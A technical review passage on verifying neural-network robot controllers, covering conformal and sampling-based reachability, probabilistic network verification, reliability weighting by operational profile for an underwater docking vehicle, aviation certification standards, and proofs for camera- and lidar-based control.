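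Many conformal methods guarantee 95% coverage only on average over possible calibration sets. With 100 calibration runs, coverage falls below 95% for about 44% of those sets. An engineer who calibrates only once should therefore prefer a method whose coverage guarantee holds with high probability over the choice of calibration set.

Scoring whole runs also takes less data than building a separate set for each step. With 50 steps, each set could miss only 0.1% of runs, and splitting the 5% risk of a bad calibration equally among the sets would bring the total to about 6,900 runs. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) avoids this splitting by combining the errors at all steps into one weighted score. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) applies conformal prediction to closed-loop runs with random starts and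 disturbances to check that neural controllers reach the goal and avoid unsafe states.

Scenario optimisation finds the smallest shape of a given type, such as a box, that contains all the sampled states. The number of runs needed depends on how many numbers describe the shape. A box in a plane is described by four numbers and needs 153 runs for 95% coverage with 95% confidence. A box for 12 state variables is described by 24 numbers and needs only about 650. An older sampling method, *GoTube* (2022), constructs a tube that contains all runs from a ball of starting states with a chosen probability. Its errors do not accumulate from step to step as they do in ordinary reachability analysis.

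A set that contains 95% of runs can still leave out an entire route that the robot sometimes takes. Suppose a delivery robot passes a pillar on the left in 97% of runs and on the right in 3%. A set that contains only the left-hand route meets the 95% requirement, even if there is a staircase on the right.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, calculated how many samples it takes to rule out such gaps. They require every reachable state to be within a distance r of the estimated set, and every state in the estimated set to be within r of a reachable one. In the worst case, the number of samples grows like (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ for n state variables and a horizon T, where L limits how quickly neighbouring runs can separate. With eight variables, halving r therefore takes 256 times as many samples. They proved that no estimator based on independent samples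 can avoid this growth. Estimating the set's shape accurately therefore takes a number of samples that depends on the number of variables, unlike estimating a probability.

They also simulated robot arms with two, three and four links, which have four, six and eight state variables. The arms used a conventional tracking controller, but sampling would work the same way with a neural controller. According to the fitted trends, halving the error takes about 12 times as many runs for the two-link arm and 65 times as many for the four-link arm. Choosing starting states that are likely to extend the set reduces these factors to about 7 and 23.

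### Sampling inside a network verifier

Bound propagation is loose partly because it overestimates the range of each neuron's input. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which estimates these ranges by sampling. It runs random inputs, typically 350,000, through the network and records the smallest and largest value at each neuron. It then widens each range by a margin calculated from the gaps between the most extreme samples. Ordinary bound propagation uses the widened ranges to bound the output.

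Their small worked example has two inputs and four hidden neurons:

| Method | Range of the output |
| --- | --- |
| Exact calculation | −33.0 to 18.89 |
| Separate intervals | −56 to 32 |
| CROWN | −42 to 24.3 |
| CROWN with PT-LiRPA | −34.9 to 24.3 |
| Sampling with margins, no bound propagation | −34.0 to 18.83 |

Sampling alone gave the tightest range, but it missed the true maximum of 18.89 despite the added margin. In this example, the linear bounds made up for the error.

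Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli added PT-LiRPA to the verifier α,β-CROWN and tested it on problems from a network verification competition. Each problem concerns a single decision by a network, so none includes a robot's physics.

| Benchmark | Problems | Verifier alone | With PT-LiRPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 45 | 0 undecided, 26 s | 0 undecided, 16 s |
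| Small lattice networks | 32 | 0 undecided, 90 s | 0 undecided, 92 s |
| Images with distorted brightness | 72 | 2 undecided, 1,554 s | 0 undecided, 409 s |
| Larger image networks | 24 | 6 undecided, 1,430 s | 0 undecided, 426 s |

PT-LiRPA classed all eight undecided problems as safe, with a stated confidence of at least 99%. No exact answers exist to check these results. There are two reasons to doubt the 99%. The margins come from a theory that is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. Branch-and-bound also draws new samples in every subregion, and the published algorithm does not reduce the permitted error to compensate, so the 99% seems to apply to one set of bounds rather than to a result that depends on many.

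### Controllers with memory and teams of robots

Verifying a controller with memory requires knowing which memory contents can occur. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) estimates this from training data. Its method, RNN-ProVe, records the controller's memory in each situation during training and trains a classifier to recognise feasible combinations of situation and memory. It then generates random memory contents, keeps those the classifier accepts, and counts how often the controller chooses an undesired action.

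The total error margin is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty of that measurement and the sampling error. In one example, these are 1%, 2% and 2%, for a total of 5%. By Hoeffding's inequality, 99.9% confidence then requires about 10,400 samples to test the classifier and another 10,400 to test the controller.

Marzari and Marchesini tested robots that navigate on a grid with obstacles. The table shows the share of memory contents that led to an undesired action, with error margins at 99% confidence.

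| Grid | Exact method | RNN-ProVe | Sampling without the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4×4 | 1.44% (223 s) | 1.42% ± 1.0 (0.03 s) | 23.9% |
| 8×8 | 13.0% (1,051 s) | 13.4% ± 1.1 (0.02 s) | 21.2% |
| 16×16 | no result in 45 minutes | 0.8% ± 2.6 (0.02 s) | 4.9% |

Without the classifier, most counted violations come from memory contents that never occur. On the 8×8 grid, the exact method used the same learned classifier as RNN-ProVe, so their agreement supports the sampling but not the classifier. Only the 4×4 result also tests the classifier, because there the exact method used the true set of feasible memories. On the 16×16 grid, the margin is larger than the estimate, so the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 3.4%.

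In the team task, two robots had to push a box together. The estimated violation rate for the worse of the two robots was 1.2% on a 10×10 grid and 1.7% on a 20×20 grid. If each robot fails to push 1.7% of the time, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 3.4%.

The percentages are also calculated as if all feasible memory contents were equally likely, so they are not failure rates in use. The method handles only discrete states and actions, and it depends on how many of the feasible memory contents appeared in training.

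### Mapping unsafe inputs

Some tools map the whole set of inputs that lead to an unsafe decision, which helps engineers decide where to retrain or when a backup controller should take over. The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares four of these tools on VCAS, a collision-avoidance network for aircraft. Coverage is the share of unsafe inputs that the map contains.

| Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
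| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP (bound propagation) | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe (sampling) | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe (sampling) | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

RF-ProVe was about 21,000 times as fast as the exact method, but much of this gain comes from accepting only 90% coverage. PREMAP, also at 90% coverage, was about 500 times as fast as the exact method, with no error. Sampling contributed a further factor of about 40. RF-ProVe's advantage over PREMAP was smaller on Dubins rejoin, a formation-flying task, where RF-ProVe took 66 seconds and PREMAP 656, though RF-ProVe also covered more of the unsafe inputs (90% against 79%).

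A map with 90% coverage is good enough for choosing training examples, but an input outside the map may still be unsafe because the map misses a tenth of the unsafe inputs.

### Rare failures and unfamiliar conditions

Measuring a rare failure rate takes far more runs than bounding it. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% of its value, at 95% confidence, takes about 384 million runs.

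Multi-level splitting reduces this number by dividing the path to failure into stages. Suppose one run in 100 brings the robot close to an obstacle, one in 100 of those leads to a skid, and one in 100 skids ends in a crash. The tester saves the states at the end of each stage and starts new runs from them. With 10,000 runs per stage, or 30,000 in total, the product of the three estimates has a typical error of about 17%. Direct simulation would need 34 million runs for the same accuracy. *Statistical Verification of Neural Networks* adapts this technique to estimate how often a network violates a property. The stages have to suit the failure, however. If the robot can also crash because a sensor suddenly cuts out, few of the extra runs will explore that path.

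Running more tests cannot correct for testing under the wrong conditions. Suppose a robot crashes in 0.1% of runs on dry floors and 5% on wet ones. Tests done only on dry floors will converge on 0.1%, but if a tenth of the real floors are wet, the true rate is 0.59%.

Huang and colleagues measured a similar effect on a simulated linear system with five state variables. A simple box around recorded states contained 97.7% of new runs under the original conditions. When the runs started at the corners of the initial set and the control input stayed at one of its limits, coverage fell to 11.3%. Their method covered almost 100% of runs in both cases because it calibrates only the model's prediction errors and allows for every permitted starting state and input. However, its sets had about six times the volume, and it still assumes that the noise doesn't change.

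Bounds on very low failure rates are especially sensitive to differences between testing and use. If the two distributions differ by 0.001 in total variation, a bound of one in a million becomes a bound of about one in a thousand. An engineer can get a tighter bound by showing, for example, that no condition is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, because the failure probability can then rise at most tenfold. But this requires knowing how often each condition occurs, and it assumes that use never involves conditions the tests could not produce.

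### Whether this is verification

*Statistical Verification of Neural Networks* treats ordinary verification as a special case that checks only whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. A single bad sensor reading was enough for Amir and colleagues' verifier to reject a Turtlebot controller, but an engineer would also want to know how common such readings are. Sampling can also use a full simulator that models foot contact and sensor noise, while a proof often covers a simplified model. A well-founded bound for such a simulator could be more useful than a proof that covers only a car starting in a square 0.05 units wide.

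Sampling cannot rule out every exception within the model, as formal verification does. A robot could complete three million test runs without crashing and still have a small set of starting states from which it always crashes. Those states may be rare in the test distribution, but a robot that parks in the same spot every night could start from one of them every morning. A proof covers all the states in its initial set, however often each occurs. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli accept this distinction, calling probabilistic and provable methods "fundamentally different in nature" and offering PT-LiRPA as a complement to proofs.

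A result that comes with its test distribution, number of runs and confidence level can reasonably be called "statistically verified", but not "verified safe", because most readers will take "verified safe" to mean that no failure exists.

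## Local proofs weighted by how often each situation occurs

A reachability proof covers every start in one region, but it doesn't show how often the robot starts there. An engineer with proofs for many small regions can add up the probabilities of the robot starting in each region that lacks a proof. If the regions cover every possible start, this sum is an upper bound on the failure probability. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) developed a method of this kind in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* and tried it on an underwater robot. The same group also estimated Markov chains from Turtlebot runs.

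### The operational profile

The weights come from software reliability engineering. Suppose a route planner crashes whenever a route includes a one-way street. It fails 30% of the time in an old city centre where 30% of routes include one, but 1% of the time in a suburb where 1% do. Its reliability depends on how people use it, so engineers describe that use with an operational profile, a list of tasks with the probability of each. J. D. Musa described the idea in a 1993 article in IEEE Software. For continuous inputs, the profile is a probability density over all possible inputs.

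Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, applied the idea to image classifiers. They define the failure probability as

λ = ∫ I(x)·Op(x) dx,

where Op(x) is the operational profile and I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies input x and 0 otherwise. This definition treats successive inputs as independent. A robot's sensor readings within a run are not independent, so the 2024 study counts a whole run as one trial, and only the starting state is random.

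| | Conventional software | Image classifier | DRL controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random event | A request to the program | An image | A starting state |
| Failure | An unsafe response | An unsafe misclassification | A crash |
| Inputs grouped by | Type of request | Similarity to a known image | Closeness to a known starting state |
| Check on each group | Testing | Estimated share of misclassified images | Reachability analysis |

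Starting states can depend on each other too. A vehicle that misses its dock and tries again starts the second attempt close to the dock, so a profile that covers only first attempts would underestimate how often attempts start there.

### Proofs for boxes, then a sum

The robot was a BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle that had to steer itself into a docking cage. An earlier paper, *Case Study* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2020), used star sets to check whether a neural controller keeps an underwater vehicle from hitting a fixed object. Dong and colleagues wanted a failure probability as well as a verdict for each start.

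The method has two levels. At the local level, it starts from an observed state of the vehicle. The sensors are noisy, so the true state could be anywhere within a small box around the observation. The reachability tool POLAR encloses all paths that start in this box. If the enclosure never touches the cage's structure or another unsafe area, every starting state in the box is safe.

At the global level, the method adds up the boxes:

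failure probability = Σᵢ P(box i)·fᵢ.

P(box i) is the probability, under the operational profile, that a mission starts in box i. The value fᵢ is 0 if the tool proved the box safe and 1 if it did not. (The paper calls the sum "reliability", although a higher value is worse.)

For example, suppose three boxes cover all possible starts:

| Box | Probability of starting there | Result | Counted as | Contribution |
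| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In front of the cage | 0.70 | Proved safe | 0 | 0 |
| Off to one side | 0.25 | Proved safe | 0 | 0 |
| Next to the cage's frame | 0.05 | Inconclusive | 1 | 0.05 |

The vehicle crashes in at most 5% of missions. This bound counts every run from the third box as a crash, although the tool found no crash there. If 2% of simulated runs from that box crash, simulation gives an overall failure probability of 0.1%, a fiftieth of the bound.

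The engineer can lower the bound by splitting the third box. If the vehicle is equally likely to start in either half and the tool proves one of them safe, the bound falls to 2.5%. The proofs remain valid when the profile changes, so the engineer can recalculate the bound without running the tool again. If a current pushes the vehicle next to the frame in 30% of missions, the bound for the original three boxes rises to 30%.

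### The change to POLAR

POLAR represents sets as Taylor models, each a polynomial with an error interval, and approximates ReLU neurons with Bernstein polynomials. The version that Dong and colleagues started from fits a Bernstein polynomial for every neuron and compares it with the ReLU at m sample points. To allow for errors between those points, it adds (b − a)/m to the largest difference, where a and b are the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input.

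This overestimates the error for a neuron whose input lies between −3 and −1. The neuron's output and the polynomial are both exactly 0, but with ten sample points, the software still adds an error interval from −0.2 to 0.2, which then passes through all later layers and steps. Using more sample points would shrink the interval but take longer.

The modified version distinguishes three cases:

- If b ≤ 0, the neuron is surely off and the output is exactly 0.
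- If a ≥ 0, the neuron is surely on and the output equals the input.
- Otherwise, the software fits a polynomial as before.

The first two cases are exact, so the change keeps the method sound. Most neurons in these experiments were off, which made most of the polynomial fits unnecessary. Over 500 samples on a single processor core, the mean computing time fell by a factor of about 19, from 128.5 seconds to 6.7. The slowest sample with the new version took 11.6 seconds, while the fastest with the old one took 124.5.

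The factor of 19 was measured against a slow baseline. Dong and colleagues ran both versions in Python, whereas the original POLAR is written in C++. The published POLAR paper by Huang and colleagues also includes an error formula for ReLU that needs no sample points. In 2023, Wang and colleagues built the same on/off shortcut into POLAR-Express, the successor by POLAR's developers. On one benchmark with a ReLU network, POLAR-Express took 1.8 seconds and POLAR took 7.1, a factor of about four. The shortcut helps, but the speedup over the C++ tool will probably be smaller than 19-fold.

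### Results in simulation and in the tank

Dong and colleagues collected data in a real water tank and assessed the controller from 500 starting states. The two-level method gave a more pessimistic result than plain simulation with the same operational profile. This is expected because a simulated run starts from a single point, while a proof has to cover the whole box around it. The proof can fail because another point in the box leads to a crash, or only because the enclosure is too large. The comparison doesn't distinguish these causes, so it doesn't show how much of the pessimism is justified.

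The controller was not very reliable by either measure. Dong and colleagues attribute this to its training, which rewarded fast docking but not safety, so the vehicle tended to head straight for the cage.

They left the original POLAR out of this comparison because its errors grew so fast that almost every starting box appeared unsafe. This finding concerns the Python version. Huang and colleagues report that the C++ version kept its enclosures tight enough to verify a quadrotor with 12 state variables over 50 steps, though with a different type of network.

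The physical vehicle started only from points that the analysis had already verified. Crashing it into the cage on purpose would have been dangerous and expensive, so Dong and colleagues studied unsafe starts in a virtual environment built from tank data. In the verified docking they show in detail, the enclosure for each next move stays clear of the cage. In an unsafe example, the enclosure grows quickly and touches the cage while the vehicle itself is still well inside it.

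Successful runs from verified points are weak evidence for the proofs, because docking safely from one point doesn't test the other points in the box. None of the physical runs started from a rejected box, so they also can't show how many of those boxes were safe.

### Whether the result is a bound

In the three-box example, the boxes cover every possible start, so the 5% is an upper bound. The 500 boxes in the study are only a sample, and covering the whole space would take far more computation. The first version of the study shows reachable sets for six state variables. Cutting each variable into ten slices would give a million boxes. At 6.7 seconds per box, checking them all would take 78 days on one core, compared with about four years at the old speed. This is feasible on a large computer, but the proofs may fail on boxes this large.

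When the boxes are sampled, the share left unproved is a statistical estimate. For 500 independent starts, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about six percentage points at 95% confidence. Simulating 500 random starts would estimate how often the vehicle crashes with the same margin, much less computation, and none of the pessimism. The boxes are worth the extra computation if the vehicle's exact starting state is unknown, because a proof then covers every state compatible with the sensor reading.

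The study's formula multiplies the result for each sampled box by that box's probability, which is correct if the boxes divide up the whole space. But if the starting states are drawn from the operational profile, frequent situations already appear more often in the sample, so the formula counts their frequency twice.

Suppose the vehicle starts in open water 90% of the time and near the frame 10% of the time, and only the starts near the frame fail. A sample of 500 then contains about 450 safe starts and 50 failures, so the unweighted failure rate is already correct at 10%. Weighting each sample again by 0.9 or 0.1 gives 50 × 0.1 / (450 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1), or about 1.2%. Dong and colleagues don't explain how they scaled the weights for their 500 states, so it is worth checking their published code for this double weighting.

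A more serious doubt is whether the proofs are sound. In the first version of the paper, from October 2022, Dong and colleagues write that POLAR became too loose after 50 steps, so they updated the input state interval at every step. The 2024 version repeats this more briefly. Whether the proofs remain sound depends on what the update did.

A sound analysis must start each step from the complete enclosure produced by the step before. Suppose a vehicle's position x starts between 0.9 and 1.1 and grows by 10% at each step. After 20 steps, it is between 6.05 and 7.40. If the software instead replaces the enclosure at each step with a new box of ±0.1 around the run that started at 1, it calculates a range of 6.62 to 6.84. With an obstacle at 7.2, the software would report that the vehicle is safe, although every start above 1.07 leads to a collision. This method correctly encloses each single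 step from a known state but not the whole run.

The paper has evidence for both readings. The update appears in the description of one experiment, where it would be harmless because the experiment only compared how tightly the two versions of POLAR bound a network's output over 200 steps. In the reliability assessment, the original POLAR failed because its errors accumulated, which suggests that the software did carry its enclosures forward. But the enclosure shown for the physical vehicle covers only its next move. Until someone confirms from the code that each whole-run proof carries its enclosures forward, the study's "verified" starts are better treated as probably safe than as proved.

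The 2022 version also describes a dead zone of ±0.1 around the target, which helps the vehicle settle and keeps the analysis from becoming too pessimistic. The dead zone doesn't affect soundness as long as the deployed vehicle has the same one.

Even with perfect software, the analysis would still assume that the model of the vehicle and the water around it is complete and that it matches the real world. Dong and colleagues name the need for a complete model as a limitation. In *From Simulation to Reality*, a study of training a controller for the same kind of docking, Bharti, Tunçay and colleagues call the transfer from simulation to the real world a major challenge, and a proof depends on the model in the same way as training does.

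Dong and colleagues estimated the operational profile by placing the vehicle randomly in the tank. The estimate changed less and less as they added samples in groups of 50, which shows that they had enough data to describe how they placed the vehicle. But a vehicle returning from a mission at sea might approach its dock from different positions.

### How the number enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. UK regulation requires one for nuclear power, for example. Dong and colleagues (2021) use a common format in which a top claim rests on more specific claims, which eventually rest on evidence. "The vehicle is acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so they replace it with the claim that the vehicle meets a list of safety requirements. A separate part of the argument must show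 that the list is complete.

To find the requirements, a team of experts first uses guide words such as "too much" and "no" to identify possible deviations. For a docking vehicle, they might note that "too much speed" could cause a collision with the cage. The team then draws a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of individual components combine to cause the collision.

Suppose the vehicle may hit the cage in at most one docking in 1,000. A faulty thruster causes a collision in 0.04% of dockings. A controller error causes one only if a separate emergency stop also fails, which happens 2% of the time. If the controller errs with probability p, the collision probability per docking is about 0.02p + 0.0004, so p may be at most 3%. The 5% bound from the three-box example is too high, but splitting the box lowers it to 2.5%, which keeps the collision probability to at most about 0.09%.

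Multiplying by 2% assumes that the emergency stop fails independently of the controller. If both rely on the same sonar, and it works badly next to the cage's frame, the stop might fail half the time in those situations. The total would then be about 1.3%, or 13 times the limit. A system can therefore be unsafe even when a component meets its own target.

The limit of one in 1,000 has to come from outside verification, and the 2021 paper lists several principles that regulators use to set such targets. French railway law, for instance, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. UK practice is to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. Dong and colleagues consider comparison with average human performance promising for many autonomous systems. For this vehicle, that could mean comparing it with a person docking it by remote control.

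The safety case also has to justify the 2.5% with evidence that the profile matches real use, that the boxes cover the profile, that the physics model is accurate and that the tool is sound. The BlueROV2 study leaves gaps on all four points, so its figure could support a safety case but would not be enough on its own.

### What aviation regulators and standards bodies accept

Aviation bodies have considered formal methods as evidence for learned components, but their first joint standard will not cover DRL. In April 2023, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace reported from a joint project that formal methods can help meet key certification objectives for neural networks, including robustness and compliance with intended behavior. Their test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for ground maintenance.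 They concluded that the tools still needed to scale better, and they didn't recommend any particular one.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers data-driven systems, including supervised and unsupervised learning, and prepares for AI that assists people or works with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to specific areas of aviation. Because both are steps in rulemaking, neither is a decision to accept a particular kind of proof.

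The technical standard, which the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together as ARP6983 and ED-324, has a narrower scope. The draft evidently has a place for formal methods, since EUROCAE's announcement *AI in Aviation* (2025) lists their use in the standard as a topic for a video by two members of the working group. But according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the first issue covers only supervised learning in which the network no longer changes after deployment. It also stops at assurance level C, on a scale where level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Reinforcement learning is left for a second issue.

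The first issue of the standard is late. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the target was June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's status page, lists the standard as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning and the gaps in the standard is due in June 2027.

US research reports suggest the same. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reviews current verification methods and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored report, develops safety arguments for a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after landing. A neural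 network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional autopilot steers.

Paul and colleagues argue that analysing a network in isolation is not enough, and that a safety argument must connect its robustness and training data to hazards for the whole aircraft. They build the argument on three properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative route to approval: the requirements express what the system is meant to do, the system meets them, and anything else it does is harmless. The report is not FAA policy, and its arguments are for networks trained by supervised learning.

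None of these rules would apply to an underwater vehicle. The developer of a DRL controller for an aircraft could include reachability proofs in a safety argument, but would have to persuade the regulator of their value without a published standard to cite.

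## Cameras, range sensors and physical robots

Most closed-loop proofs assume that the controller receives the robot's true state. If the robot uses a camera, the controller receives an image instead, so a proof has to cover every image the camera could take from each state.

The number of inputs alone rules out the earlier methods. The taxiing aircraft in several of the studies below has two state variables, its distance from the centre line and its heading. Its camera image contains 128 values even after shrinking to 8 × 16 grey pixels, and splitting each pixel's range in half would produce about 3 × 10³⁸ regions. A colour image of 360 × 200 pixels contains 216,000 values.

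More fundamentally, no formula defines which images a camera could capture in a given state. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of requiring a network to recognise every image of a car five metres ahead. This requirement has no precise mathematical meaning, because the images also depend on the weather, the car's appearance and whatever else is on the road. Small bounds around each pixel of a known image would cover camera noise, but not a shadow or a skid mark.

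Researchers therefore replace the sensor with a substitute that a tool can calculate with:

| Substitute | What the result covers | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A geometric formula for each reading | Every reading the formula gives | Reflections and missing readings |
| A network that generates images | Every image the network can generate | Scenes it never generates |
| A bound on the estimation error | Every error within the bound | Larger errors |
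| A table of error frequencies | A failure probability at those frequencies | Changed light, errors that persist |

### A formula for each lidar ray

Lidar is easier to model than a camera because each ray measures a distance. *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for the lidar readings of a small racing car in a hallway with right-angled turns. If the wall is a distance D away and a ray makes an angle a with the shortest line to the wall, the reading is D/cos(a), up to a maximum of 5 metres.

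Readings from rays that run almost parallel to a wall are hard to bound because they change sharply as the car turns. With the wall 0.75 metres away, a one-degree turn changes the reading of a head-on ray by a tenth of a millimetre. If the ray is instead 80 degrees from the perpendicular, the same turn can lengthen it from 4.32 to 4.79 metres. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, and the software has to follow both cases.

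Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 DRL controllers that set a car's steering ten times a second from 21 lidar rays; the real sensor has 1,081. Each controller had to keep the car at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, from any start within a 20-centimetre range. The tool Verisig proved this for seven of the controllers. For two of these, it had to cut the starting range into 100 pieces, which took over an hour each on average. The network took about a tenth of the total computing time, and the car's motion and the lidar formula took the rest. With 41 rays, two of the 100 pieces were still unfinished after 24 hours, and with 61 rays Verisig produced no proof.

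The team then ran each controller ten times on the physical car, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Reflective surfaces can deflect a ray, which the sensor then reports as open space. The team did these runs once with most of the reflective surfaces covered and once with the hallway unmodified.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
| --- | --- | --- |
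| 7 with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

When the surfaces were covered, 91% of runs were safe with a proof and 90% without one. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlated strongly with safe behavior in this setting, but the counts don't support much of a correlation. The counts do suggest the lidar formula was fairly accurate in that hallway, where the remaining crashes came from lidar faults that the covering had not eliminated.

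In the unmodified hallway, the two proved controllers that had needed 100 pieces apiece completed zero and two of their ten runs safely. The other five had needed 40 pieces apiece, and each completed nine of its ten runs safely. The number of pieces therefore predicted safety in the physical runs better than whether a controller had been proved. This may be because controllers that need many pieces can react sharply to small changes in their readings. But the two groups were also trained with different algorithms, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

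The proofs were correct, but they covered only a hallway in which every ray returns. Deleting five rays near the turn in simulation reproduced the problem, and the controller that had failed all ten physical runs was safe in 24% of the simulated runs. Ivanov and colleagues could not train a controller that withstood missing rays. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), a later study of the same car, treats the missing rays as adversarial noise that a sensor model has to include.

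### Generated images

Camera images are too complicated to describe with a formula, but a neural network can learn to generate them. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 runway images from the flight simulator X-Plane. A GAN has a generator, which produces images, and a second network, which learns to distinguish them from the training images. The generator's inputs were the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent differences between images from the same position, such as where the dashes of the centre line appear.

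Joining the generator to the controller gives one network that an ordinary verifier can handle, with four inputs and a steering command as output. In the controller, a learned network estimates the position and heading from the image, and a fixed formula converts them into a steering angle.

Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there, provided that the camera produces only images the generator can produce.

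The researchers checked the generator by calculating how close it could come to each training image. One version could produce only images of the gaps between the centre-line dashes. A proof using that version would have been formally correct but would not have covered any image with a dash in it. The check can't detect what is missing from the training images, which all came from one 200-metre stretch of a single simulated runway.

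In this method, Katz and colleagues rounded the reachable set up to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues shrank the final set from 661 cells to 383 by analysing the image generator, controller and physics together, and to 240 by rounding only after every second step.

Rounding causes larger errors in their other test, in which a car has to brake for a stationary vehicle. Each cell is 0.6 metres long, and the controller acts 20 times a second. A car moving at 0.2 metres per second covers one centimetre per step, which can take it just across the edge of its cell. The software then treats the whole next cell as reachable. After 100 steps, the computed set extends 60 metres to the obstacle, although the car could have moved at most one metre.

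Two years later, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) settled all 10,000 cells of this problem. The procedure tries random simulation first, then forward analysis with splitting, and finally works backward from the collision.

| Method | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cai and colleagues, rounding at every step | 0 | 3,463 | 6,537 |
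| Cai and colleagues, every second step | 384 | 3,463 | 6,153 |
| Cai and colleagues, every third step | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |

The complete result took 1,043 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, and backward analysis supplied more than half of the proofs. The braking controller, unlike the taxiing one, was trained with DRL. No controller could make most of its unsafe cells safe, because even at full braking, about 7.9 metres per second squared, the car would hit the obstacle from almost a third of all combinations of distance and speed.

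Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the GAN with a world model, a network trained to predict what an environment looks like, whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting. The GAN's extra inputs have no physical meaning, so a proof that covers a range of them doesn't correspond to any known range of weather or light. On colour images, the world model scored 0.823 for structural similarity to unseen simulator frames, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.489 for the GAN. With the world model, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found 3,498 unsafe. Nearly all of the other 1,825 had yet to be analysed.

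A closer match makes the proof more informative, but Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces. The training and test images both came from a simulator.

### A bound on the estimation error

Verification can also leave out the images and assume only that the estimated state is never too far from the true one. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) does this by assigning every state a value equal to the smallest safety margin the robot will have before the horizon if every error is as bad as possible. A positive value means that the robot is safe.

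Let l(x) be the margin in state x, such as the distance to the edge of the runway, which is negative once the aircraft has left it. At the horizon the value is simply l(x). The software then works backward in short time steps δ:

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), minₑ V(next(x, e), t + δ) },

where e ranges over all errors within the bound. As δ shrinks, this rule turns into a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a type of partial differential equation.

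Suppose an aircraft is 8 metres from the centre line, the runway's edge is at 10 metres, and the controller moves the aircraft towards the centre by half the estimated distance. With an estimation error e, the next position is 8 − 0.5(8 + e) = 4 − 0.5e. If errors stay below 4 metres, the aircraft will be at most 6 metres from the centre, so the value, which is the smallest margin, is the present 2 metres. If errors can reach 14 metres, the aircraft could be 11 metres from the centre, and the value is −1 metre.

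In the standard method, the robot knows its state exactly and takes the best available action. Lin, Pinto and Bansal instead fix the controller, so they consider the worst case only over state-estimate errors and outside disturbances. If the controller is a neural network, a verifier first bounds the commands it could output for any state estimate within the error bound.

For the taxiing aircraft, the error bounds cover a chosen share of the perception network's measured errors on X-Plane images. If the aircraft starts on the centre line, it provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds when the bounds cover 99.68% of the errors. When they cover 99.7%, the proof fails, although it still succeeds with other steering settings.

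The uncovered 0.32% can matter over a whole run. If the errors were independent and the aircraft took one image a second, the chance of at least one error outside the bounds in 20 seconds would be 6%. At 20 images a second, it would be 72%. An error outside the bounds wouldn't necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof doesn't apply to a run that contains one.

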